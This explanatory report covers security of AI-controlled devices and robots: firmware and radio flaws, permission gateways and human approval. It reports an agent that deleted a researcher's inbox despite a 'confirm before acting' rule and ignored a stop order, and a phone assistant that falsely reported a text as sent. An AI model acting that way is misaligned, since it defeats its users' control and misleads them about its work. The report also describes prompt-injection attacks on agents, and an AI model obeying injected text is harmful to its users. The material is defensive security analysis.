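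The experiment covers one stage of an attack, from limited access to full control, on one television. One success is not enough to estimate how often an agent would manage this on other devices. But models have improved considerably since April 2026, and Phan says the next step is an attack carried out by AI from start to finish.

A model that already runs on a vulnerable device may not need the initial break-in that Calif's researchers carried out. Suppose the home controller's model has no function for the lock but can run short programs, because its designers wanted it to calculate heating costs. If the controller has a flawed driver like the television's, the ability to run programs could be enough for the model to gain root access and open the door.

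Something would still have to trigger this, such as an injected instruction or a task that the model could finish only by getting past a restriction. A model in a product would also normally lack the source code and the build computer that Codex had. A model that can only choose a temperature between 15 and 24 degrees could not use the flaw, because it cannot run a program.

### Firmware that accepts unsigned code

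Manufacturers can protect firmware with digital signatures. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and each device uses the matching public key to check the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, and changing one bit of the firmware makes it invalid. In secure boot, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first program before starting it. That program checks the next one, and so on until the kernel is running. If a check fails, the device halts or starts a spare copy. A device with signed updates also checks the signature on new firmware before installing it.

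Some products check firmware updates only with a checksum, a short number calculated from the firmware. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, protected its updates only with a 16-bit checksum. This checksum has 65,536 possible values, so it detects nearly all accidental damage. But it involves no secret, so anyone who alters the firmware can calculate a matching checksum. The team also sent unsigned firmware data over Bluetooth to the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot, which accepted it. They used harmless test data and did not report installing a working replacement.

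Malicious firmware gives an intruder the same credentials, sensors and command channel as root access, usually for longer. It can copy new passwords when the owner changes them. It can also survive a factory reset, which often erases only settings and apps, and report a false version number so that the device seems up to date. Reinstalling the language model wouldn't help, since the firmware could alter the new copy's input or commands.

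Secure boot works only if every program in the start-up chain checks the next. Android Authority's *New Qualcomm exploit chain brings bootloader unlocking freedom to Android flagships* describes a flaw that came to light in March 2026 in Qualcomm's start-up software for Android 16 phones. The software checked that the next program was of the right type but not that it was authentic. Combined with other flaws, this let people unlock the bootloader on phones in the Xiaomi 17 series. Some owners welcome this because they want to install a different operating system. On a phone with an assistant like Doubao, however, the check also protects the operating system that keeps other apps from using the assistant's permissions.

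The code that installs updates can be faulty too. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Amazon Smart Plug OTA Update Process Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports a memory error in the update process of Amazon's Smart Plug. An attacker on the same network could use it to run code on the plug without logging in. Amazon fixed the error in version 3.1.212. If a home assistant switched a heater through an unpatched plug, the attacker could switch the heater as well.

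A valid signature confirms where software came from but not whether it is safe. The driver in the television, for example, was in Samsung's own release. An intruder may also be able to reinstall old firmware that still has its flaws. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how two researchers began work on a Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, by installing a firmware version with a known way to gain access. A device can block such downgrades by storing the lowest version number it will accept and raising that number after each security update.

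### Radios that accept set-up messages

A new device has no owner or Wi-Fi password set, so it has to accept its first instructions from an unknown sender, usually a phone app that connects over Bluetooth. Careful designs allow this only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on the device, or require a code printed on it. If a device accepts set-up messages from anyone nearby at any time, an intruder has the same opportunity to configure it as the owner.

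IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that in September 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in how Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids received Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. An attacker could use the flaw to gain root access, and the researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others within range.

On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme disclosed two new ways to take over the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the ordinary G1. One uses a Bluetooth flaw. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, states that a nearby attacker needs neither pairing nor credentials to exploit it. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the robot accepted only the first message without pairing, and that later steps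 required a secret key belonging to that robot. Unitree's cloud service would give the key to anyone with a Unitree account, because it did not check who owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme reached the code that handles Wi-Fi settings, where a memory error led to root access.

The second route started from the local network and went through software for the robot's AI features. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) places one of the faults in the "knowledge upload" function of a component named chat_go, which Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* identifies as the robot's artificial intelligence module. The function did not properly restrict where an uploaded file could go, an ordinary programming mistake that Laflamme could exploit without fooling a language model. But a robot with no AI features would presumably not have had the upload function,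 so adding a model can create a way in even if the model behaves perfectly.

Both routes gave access to the computer that controls the robot's motors, camera and speaker. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), the flaws affected robots with hardware revision V1.0 and firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and Laflamme reproduced them on four robots. Laflamme also made one compromised robot take over another automatically, but tested this only on two robots in one room.

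Unitree fixed the flaw in its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published. A Bluetooth attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree also released firmware version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not confirmed this.

Manufacturers may deliberately leave flaws in robots sold to researchers, because these buyers want low-level access. After reporting two earlier flaws in the Go2, Laflamme wrote that Unitree had released patches but would probably leave one of the flaws in the EDU versions for this reason.

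*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a December 2025 demonstration on a Unitree humanoid robot by Qu Shipei of Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller and then, at Qu's command, rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist. A colleague of Qu's explained that the hacker first takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. The article does not identify the flaw or mention a voice assistant, so it is not evidence that the attack used the robot's built-in voice agent. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer quoted in the article, pointed to developer features such as remote login, which makers of mature products like cars usually turn off before sale.

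The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, did not require a login. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory of 27 July, covers three flaws associated with version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page, watch through its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop. An intruder with a modified app could join an operator's session unnoticed. Someone on the local network could also disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control, which would presumably leave them unable to send an emergency stop over the same connection. The advisory lists no known exploitation and no fix.

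### One certificate for a whole fleet

An intruder can attack a device remotely if it takes its commands from the internet. Each Shark robot vacuum uses a digital certificate to identify itself to a cloud service that runs on Amazon's computers. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) describes how a researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark RV2320EDUS and found that its certificate could also be used for other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The service checked that a certificate was genuine but did not restrict it to the vacuum it was issued to. In Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026), a penetration tester called this a classic confusion of authentication, which establishes who someone is, with authorisation, which determines what they may do.

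The researcher tokay0 used a certificate from one purchased vacuum to take control of another. On models with the necessary hardware, an intruder could get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. While watching one region for 24 hours, tokay0 counted more than 1.5 million serial numbers and saw replies associated with the command feature from about 674,000 of them. This indicates how many vacuums an attacker might have reached, though Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that nobody hacked all of them.

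According to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, Tokay0 first reported the flaw to the manufacturer, SharkNinja, on 1 March and published it in July, before it was fixed. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July, 141 days after the first report. In a statement quoted in Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), the company said it had "completely addressed" the problem. The fix was in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

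Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the whole fleet of Hookii Neomow robot lawnmowers shared one set of credentials. These led to a message server that still had its default administrator password. From that server, they could list 267 connected lawnmowers and send commands to any of them.

A cloud service that passes a language model's commands to thousands of homes could make the same mistake by accepting each controller's credentials for every home. An intruder who broke into one controller could then use the model's command channel to reach all the homes. If the credentials worked only for the controller's own home, the intruder would gain control of only that home's locks and heaters.

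### AI-assisted discovery

The published accounts of the Shark and Vision 60 flaws mention no language model, as a target or a tool. In other cases, AI helped to find the flaw. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that in February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer, was using AI to build an app for steering a DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller and ended up with access to about 6,700 vacuums around the world, including their live video and floor plans. DJI has since released updates, although some security concerns remained at the time.

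Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues deliberately used an AI agent to look for flaws in three consumer robots. They gave it the robots' names but no technical documents. People guided the agent and stepped in when its tests reached the manufacturers' cloud services. It found 38 flaws: nine in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth commands from any device in range, and some of its 177 commands were for the motors. The window cleaner also accepted motor commands, and the team warns that an attacker might be able to turn off its suction while it is on a window. The team had working demonstrations of many of the flaws, but not all.

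The study claims that finding these flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, but its own evidence suggests a smaller change. The agent was three to five times faster than experts using traditional methods, based on approximate times rather than controlled measurements, and a separate team of people got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. Most of the flaws were also basic, such as missing passwords. Alias Robotics, which led the study, develops the agent and a defensive product for robots, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that robots need better defences.

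The more important change is probably that the work now requires less expertise. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a co-author of the study, compares it with 2017 research that found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots. The types of flaw were the same nine years later, including unsigned firmware and network services without passwords. But in 2017 an attacker needed to know how robots' software fits together, whereas a language model can now supply much of that knowledge. A flaw that sat unnoticed for years can therefore become more likely to cause harm without any change to the device, which raises p in the formula for expected loss.

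Models can also find flaws in better-protected systems. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published results in which its Claude models, given existing code and no hints, found 11 of 21 previously known flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the models also found new flaws, including more than a hundred in a part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before running them. Another, since patched, was in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip. Caliptra performs the first checks in secure boot, so a flaw there can undermine every later check.

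Manufacturers can use the same tools before they sell a product, but finding a flaw helps owners only if somebody fixes it. When the researchers contacted Hypershell, the company replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions."

### What a database of robot flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 (79.1 percent) described flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require access to the device's software first, as the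 Samsung driver flaw did.

The analysis counts 255 records specific to robots. An attacker could use 167 of these (65.5 percent) over a network without logging in or needing any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8 percent), compared with 90 percent for AI software. It also judged that 81 (31.8 percent) could seriously affect physical safety, but this is its own assessment, not a count of injuries or demonstrated attacks.

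The security company VicOne, a subsidiary of Trend Micro, helped build the database, and researchers from its laboratory organise the community's hacking events. VicOne sells security products for robots, so it benefits if buyers think robots are dangerous. The counts rest on public disclosures, so this conflict of interest is no reason to reject them. It matters more for the safety judgements, because the group had to decide what counted as serious.

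Researchers report the flaws they look for, in the robots they can afford, and flaws they can test from a laptop are easier to find than those that require opening a chip. The count of eight records involving physical contact is therefore poor evidence that physical attacks, such as the electromagnetic pulses used on the robot arm, are rare or difficult. Records that list no fix can also be missing information. The day after Laflamme's disclosure, The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version for the G1 EDU, although Unitree reportedly released one four days later.

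The percentages also don't give the chance that an intruder will attack a particular device. A flaw in a laboratory prototype and a flaw that affects hundreds of thousands of vacuums each count as one record. For a home controller, the figures support starting with the radios and cloud accounts, but they don't provide a value for p.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. After learning of such a flaw, a manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents on the same 24- and 72-hour schedule, and inform affected users.

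The Act's duties on design and updates apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix flaws without delay and generally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where appropriate, devices must install these updates automatically unless the owner opts out. The Act also requires protection against unauthorised changes to programs and commands, and secure distribution of updates. It does not prescribe a method, but an exoskeleton that protects its firmware only with a checksum would probably not meet these requirements. Manufacturers will also need a policy for handling outside reports of flaws, which Hypershell's reply suggests it did not have.

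The reporting duty would probably not have applied to the G1, Shark or Vision 60 flaws even if it had been in force earlier, because researchers found them and there was no public evidence of attacks. The later duty to fix flaws without delay would be more relevant to SharkNinja's 141 days. The Act covers cloud services that a manufacturer designs as a necessary part of its product, so the company would not be exempt merely because the mistake was on a server. Products made exclusively for defence are exempt, which may matter for some versions of the Vision 60.

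According to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, a separate EU law on machinery requires that, from 20 January 2027, the control systems of machines, including robots, not create a dangerous situation even when a malicious outsider interferes with them.

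## Limiting which commands a model can send

Manufacturers can take months to fix a reported flaw, and they can't fix one they don't know about. Until a flaw is fixed, the damage it can do depends partly on which commands the device accepts from its model. A manufacturer can restrict those commands before anyone knows which sensor, chip or radio will fail.

### Least privilege and excessive agency

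The idea is decades older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that having few privileges limits the damage a program can do through an accident or error.

Their paper lists seven other principles, and two of them apply directly to a device run by a model. One is to refuse everything that the rules do not expressly allow. If the designers of a home controller forget to permit temperature changes, the owner notices the cold room and complains the same day. If they instead list forbidden actions and forget to include unlocking the door, the omission goes unnoticed until somebody exploits it. The other is to check every request and to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check.

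OWASP, an open-source security community known for its lists of common software weaknesses, applies the idea to language models. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model malfunction. The entry names invented facts and prompt injection as triggers, but the definition also covers malfunctions caused by a broken thermometer or a flipped bit. Excessive agency was sixth on the 2025 list. OWASP (2026) released a new list in September, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says excessive agency is third on it.

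OWASP divides the causes of excessive agency into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A home controller has excessive functionality if the engineers forgot to remove a test function that lets the model switch the heater's relay directly. It has excessive permissions if the function that sets the temperature logs in to the heater with an administrator account that can also replace the firmware. It has excessive autonomy if the model can unlock the front door without anyone's approval.

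Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, if developers remove a firmware function from the model's list but leave the administrator account unchanged, an intruder who copies that account's token can still replace the firmware. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to app makers, recommends tools that do one specific thing over tools that can run any command. Like OWASP, it tells developers not to rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed.

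Least privilege is harder to apply to a language model than to an ordinary program. A thermostat's software does the same job every day, so its maker can work out the necessary permissions once. A language model's job changes with each request, so it "represents all possible programs at once", as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) puts it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a shift towards systems that limit a model's permissions at each step to those the step requires.

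### A permission list for the home controller

For a device, the designers have to decide which functions the model can call, which values each function accepts, how long the permission lasts, how often the model may use it, and whether a person has to approve. A list for the home controller might look like this:

| Function | Accepted values | Permission lasts | Maximum rate | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
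| Read the temperature | None | 12 hours | Once a minute | No |
| Set the room temperature | 15 to 24 °C | 12 hours | 4 times an hour | No |
| Lock the door | None | 12 hours | 6 times an hour | No |
| Unlock the door | None | 2 minutes after approval | Once per approval | Yes |

The model cannot set the heater's power, change firmware or run programs, because those functions are not on the list. The heater's own thermostat keeps the room at the chosen temperature.

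Short-lived, narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do with a stolen token. An intruder who copied the token for this list could use it for at most 12 hours and could not open the door with it.

OWASP classes rate limits as a way to reduce damage, because they do not prevent a wrong action. They give people time to notice a problem before it grows. They would also stop a model from repeating a command that keeps failing, as the office robot did when it tried about 20 times to use a broken charging dock.

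The model needs approval to unlock a door because locking it again would not undo a burglary. Requiring approval should not trap anyone in a fire, as long as people inside can open the door by hand.

Writing these rules into the model's prompt would not enforce them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Enforcing the rules requires a gateway, software between the model and the device that checks each command before passing it on.

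### How the Device Context Protocol checks a command

*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) describes a gateway for small devices. Many developers connect models to software tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which needs more memory than the cheapest microcontrollers have. An adaptation called IoT-MCP runs on smaller hardware but does not restrict what each caller may do. The Device Context Protocol (DCP) adds those restrictions and uses much shorter messages.

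The process starts with a manifest, a file in which the manufacturer lists every function of the device. For each function, the manifest gives the arguments, their units, the accepted range and the capability a caller needs. A lamp's brightness, for example, is a percentage from 0 to 100 and requires the capability "lamp.write". The gateway includes the units in the description it gives the model, so the model is less likely to send a temperature in Fahrenheit to a heater that expects Celsius.

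At the start of a session, the gateway issues a token that lists the model's capabilities and an expiry time. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket, and DCP signs its tokens to make them hard to forge. The signature is a code that the gateway calculates from the token's contents and a secret key. If anyone adds "door.unlock" to the list or extends the expiry time, the code no longer matches, and nobody can calculate a new one without the key.

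When the model calls a function, the gateway first checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether the token includes the necessary capability. It then looks up the function in the manifest and checks that each argument is present, has the right type and is within range. If any check fails, the gateway returns an error and sends nothing to the device.

Some functions also allow a dry run, in which the device predicts the result of a command without carrying it out. Yang recommends this before irreversible actions such as unlocking a door. A dry run can reveal unintended effects of a command, but it is less useful when the command itself is a mistake. For example, if the model is about to unlock a door because a false reading indicates that the house is on fire, the dry run will correctly predict that the door will unlock, and the model will go ahead.

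Finally, the gateway sends the device a compact message, typically 19 bytes, compared with about 180 for MCP. The checks add almost no time. On the same test board, a command and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds with DCP and 15.59 with an IoT-MCP-style format without checks.

DCP handles the functions, values and durations in the home controller's list. The controller would need extra code for rate limits, which Yang leaves as an open question, and for the owner's approval.

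### The test with 675 calls

Yang tested the checks with a smart lamp that had three functions: setting the brightness, setting a text label and rebooting. Yang gave each of 60 prompts designed to produce bad commands three times to five models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax. The prompts covered out-of-range values, confused units, wrong types, nonexistent functions, functions the model had no permission to use, and prompt injection. Yang ran all 675 resulting tool calls through the checks of DCP, MCP, IoT-MCP and OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services.

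The models tried 138 times to reboot the lamp without permission. DCP rejected every attempt, and MCP and IoT-MCP rejected none. This result follows almost directly from DCP's design, because DCP requires a capability for every function and the session did not include the one for rebooting. It confirms that the software enforces its rule, but a developer using MCP could have got much the same result by leaving the reboot function off the model's list.

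The prompt injections led to 160 calls, of which DCP rejected 125, or 78 percent, while the MCP formats rejected about 1 percent. Only seven of the 160 calls tried to reboot the lamp, and all seven failed for lack of permission. In the other 153, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label. Rules on label length and pattern stopped 118 of these, and 35 got through. An odd label does no harm by itself, but a model that later reads it could treat the text as an instruction.

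DCP did not have those rules for text when Yang first ran the experiment. Its manifest could limit numbers but not the length or pattern of a label, so DCP let every injected label through and rejected only 30 percent of the injection calls. OpenAPI, whose schema did restrict the text, rejected about 50 percent. Yang added the missing rules in 12 lines of code and repeated the test on the same 295 calls, and DCP's rejection rate rose to 50 percent, matching OpenAPI's. The figure of 78 percent comes from the later, larger set. A gateway can apply only the rules that somebody has thought to write, and Yang added these only after the first test showed they were missing.

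A well-written OpenAPI schema did as well as DCP in every category of the final test. Yang therefore argues for DCP on the grounds that it fits on cheap hardware. On a small microcontroller, it adds 27.6 kilobytes of program code and uses 0.6 kilobytes of working memory, while software for OpenAPI typically needs tens of megabytes. But the checks run on the gateway, a larger computer. A manufacturer that already has a gateway could probably write OpenAPI-style rules there and get the same protection.

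DCP's range checks rejected only 11 percent of the calls that followed prompts for out-of-range values and 6 percent of those that followed prompts with confused units, because the models usually corrected the mistake themselves. When asked for a brightness of 200, for example, they tended to send 100. The test included no closed models from the leading American companies, and newer models would presumably correct even more of these mistakes. Range checks are therefore less important for careless requests, but no less important when a model's input or memory is wrong.

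### Three commands on the example device

Suppose that the home controller has a gateway that enforces its permission list, and that the model sends three commands on the same evening.

The owner asks for 72 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit, and the model sends 72 to a function that expects Celsius. The function exists and the token is valid, but 72 is above the limit of 24, so the gateway rejects the command and returns an error that includes the accepted range. The model can then convert the number and send 22.

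Later, a faulty driver reports the temperature as 64 degrees. The model infers that there is a fire and tries to unlock the door. Its token doesn't include the capability to unlock it, so the gateway rejects the command without checking whether there is a fire. It can then ask the owner for approval.

For the third command, suppose that the driver works again but the thermometer has drifted and reads five degrees too low. The room is at 21 degrees, as the owner wants, but the model receives a reading of 16 and sends a command to raise the heater's setting to 24. The function is on the list, the token is valid, the value is in range, and the model has changed the temperature only once in the past hour. The gateway therefore passes the command, and the heater warms the room above the temperature the owner wants.

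The third command is within the rules, so checking the command alone cannot catch the error. The gateway could also apply the tests for false readings described earlier, but they can miss a slow drift. The list still limits the consequences, since the room gets no warmer than 24 degrees and the owner wastes some energy. If the list had included direct control of the heater's power, a command for 100 percent would also have been in range, despite the risk of fire. Choosing the functions and ranges is therefore more important than checking commands against them precisely.

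### Aura

A model that operates a phone by tapping the screen, as Doubao does, has no short list of functions that a gateway could check. The operating system receives the same kind of input whether a tap opens a recipe or confirms a payment. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose replacing screen control with requests between separate programs. Their design, Aura, divides the assistant's authority among several agents.

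The System Agent is a language model that interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but cannot operate other apps. Each app has its own App Agent, which runs in isolation and receives only the details it needs for its task. For instance, an agent that books tickets cannot read the phone's notifications, whereas an assistant that takes screenshots will capture any private message on the screen. All requests between the agents go through the Agent Kernel.

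Every agent has an identity card that sets fixed limits on which permissions it may ever request and which internet addresses it may contact. A central registry signs the card and can refuse unreasonable limits, such as one that would let a calculator use the camera. During a task, the System Agent's model works out the smallest set of permissions the current step needs. The Agent Kernel rejects any permission outside the card's limits and asks the user about any others that the agent does not yet hold.

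When a model chooses permissions, a manipulated prompt may lead to a broader request than the user intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out this weakness in similar systems. Aura's ceiling limits how far such a request can go, because the model cannot change the ceiling.

The Agent Kernel also pauses every sensitive operation, such as making a payment, reading contacts, installing software or sending data to the internet. It tracks where information came from by marking text from websites and other apps, along with anything the model derives from that text. Marked information cannot go into a sensitive operation until the user approves. A second language model then compares the operation with the original request and either allows it or prompts the user.

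The same method could help with hardware faults. If a home controller marked its temperature readings as outside information, it would need the owner's approval to unlock the door because of a reading. But nearly everything a heating controller does depends on the thermometer, so the designers would have to require approval only for the lock and a few other functions, or the owner would receive requests all day.

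Zou, Guo and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of tests for phone agents. Thirty-five of the tasks were ordinary, such as setting an alarm, and the other 45 were attempts to get the assistant to do something harmful.

| Result | Aura | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) |
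| Harmful tasks carried out | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) |
| Average time per ordinary task | 69 seconds | 441 seconds | 513 seconds |

The differences are large, but the test does not show how much of them the Agent Kernel caused. Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock versions of the apps' functions and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while Doubao used its own models and had to navigate screens. Structured functions alone would make an assistant faster and more reliable.

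The advantage came from 35 of the harmful tasks, which concerned private information, offensive content, bias and ethics. The other ten contained prompt injections, and both versions of Doubao already resisted all of them. In one of the 35, the user asked the assistant to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note not to share it. Doubao forwarded the passcode, and Aura's second model blocked the message. This check is useful, but it depends on a model's judgement rather than on a fixed limit to its authority.

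On a phone without a SIM card, both versions of Doubao reported sending a text message, although the screen showed that it had failed to send. Aura's functions return an explicit status, such as "failed", which is harder for a model to miss than a message on the screen.

Aura failed two ordinary tasks. In one, the System Agent misread signs of success and kept calling the same function until the test reached its 800-second limit. A rate limit could have cut this short. In the other, the second model rejected a harmless action as dangerous.

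### A compromised gateway

Both designs concentrate their checks in one place. A DCP device normally treats any message it receives as already checked by the gateway. Yang chose this to spare cheap chips much of the security work, but an intruder with full control of the gateway can skip the checks, issue new tokens and send any command. DCP can also sign each message, which helps against an outsider who sends false messages over the same cable or radio, but not against an intruder in the gateway, because the gateway holds the key.

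Aura protects its Agent Kernel better by running it in a part of the processor that is isolated from the rest of the phone's software. The kernel starts only if secure boot confirms that nobody has altered it, and if the check fails, the agents do not run. The check stops an intruder from installing a modified kernel, but not from exploiting a mistake in the genuine one or in secure boot.

A gateway should be small. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes in a protection mechanism do not show up in normal use, so somebody has to look for them by reading the code line by line. DCP's gateway is about 1,800 lines of Python, which one careful engineer can read. Aura's Agent Kernel contains text filters, a model that recognises names and addresses, a system for marking information and a second language model, and would take far longer to check.

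Another of their principles is to require two separately held keys for important actions. The front-door lock could accept an unlock command only if both the gateway and the owner's phone had signed it. An intruder who controlled the gateway could then turn up the heating but not open the door. The 24-degree limit would no longer apply, so the heater would need its own cut-out.

### Harmful combinations

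A single capability often permits several actions. Yang notes that a DCP token grants whole capabilities and cannot restrict a caller to particular functions, values or rates. If a manufacturer defines one capability called "door.write" for both locking and unlocking, a model that needs to lock the door at night can also unlock it. A token also cannot limit a guest to temperatures between 18 and 21 degrees, because the manifest sets the range for everyone.

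Even fine-grained permissions can allow commands that are harmless alone but cause damage together. Suppose a home assistant is allowed to open the bath tap and close the drain. A gateway that checks each command separately will pass both, which can flood the bathroom. To prevent this, the gateway has to track whether the drain is closed and limit how long the tap may run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in office software. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the tool is permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

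Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of cases in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with a small loss of legitimate work. Physical effects are harder to trace than what an agent copied into a file, because a room may be warm from the heater, the sun or a crowd of guests.

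### Asking a person

Human approval can catch errors that fixed rules miss, but only if the person has enough information and pays attention. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt that briefly described the next action. They approved 32.5 percent when they saw a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2 percent when they saw a summary of the actions' combined consequence.

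Most of the improvement came from giving people the information in either form. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version. With the summary, the median decision took 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 with the ordinary prompt, and people approved 85.8 percent of the legitimate requests instead of 91.7.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much approval would help with the home controller. In the earlier example, a false high reading led to an expected loss of $4 a year through the lock. If owners approved mistaken unlock requests as often as the volunteers approved unsafe ones, the loss would fall to $2.20 with an ordinary prompt and to about $0.97 with a summary. Removing the unlock function would reduce it to zero. A prompt containing only the question "Unlock the front door?" is therefore inadequate. The owner also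 needs to know that the request is a response to a suspected fire, that the reading rose from 18 to 64 degrees within a minute, and that no other sensor has confirmed it.

People who see many prompts stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents. Only three read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. If a user chose "Always Allow" for an unlock command, the two-minute permission in the example list would become permanent.

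Setting rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts worked badly in Yan's experiment. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action separately, some left the decisions to a model, and others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things.

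The people with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. But the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approving each action and 14.5 points lower than with the model's review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through under these rules, a person had approved 133 when asked.

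The experiment compared whole designs, so it cannot show why people with rules approved more, but it suggests that a manufacturer should not expect owners to write a strict permission list. For functions that a household rarely needs, a default of "never" would probably protect more people than a default of "ask".

### The cost of narrow authority

Every restriction will sometimes block something the owner wants. A limit of 24 degrees is a nuisance for someone who is ill and feels cold. An approval step for the lock is a nuisance when the owner's hands are full of shopping, and it keeps a plumber out if the owner is on a plane and can't respond.

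Limits on commands can also be a problem for developers. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent for Home Assistant, a program that connects devices in the home. The researchers found Home Assistant's interface for language models too limited because it excluded all administrative tasks, so they used the general interface, with a token that the user could revoke at any time. They also left critical devices out of the test home, which reduced the possible harm without restricting the agent's functions. A manufacturer can do the same by keeping the lock off the model's network, if customers will accept a lock they cannot open by voice.

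Owners are tempted to give a model broad authority because they see the benefits every day, while the harm it permits may occur once in many years. An owner who finds the assistant too restricted may give it full access, which removes the protection of the permission list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks that a system prevents.

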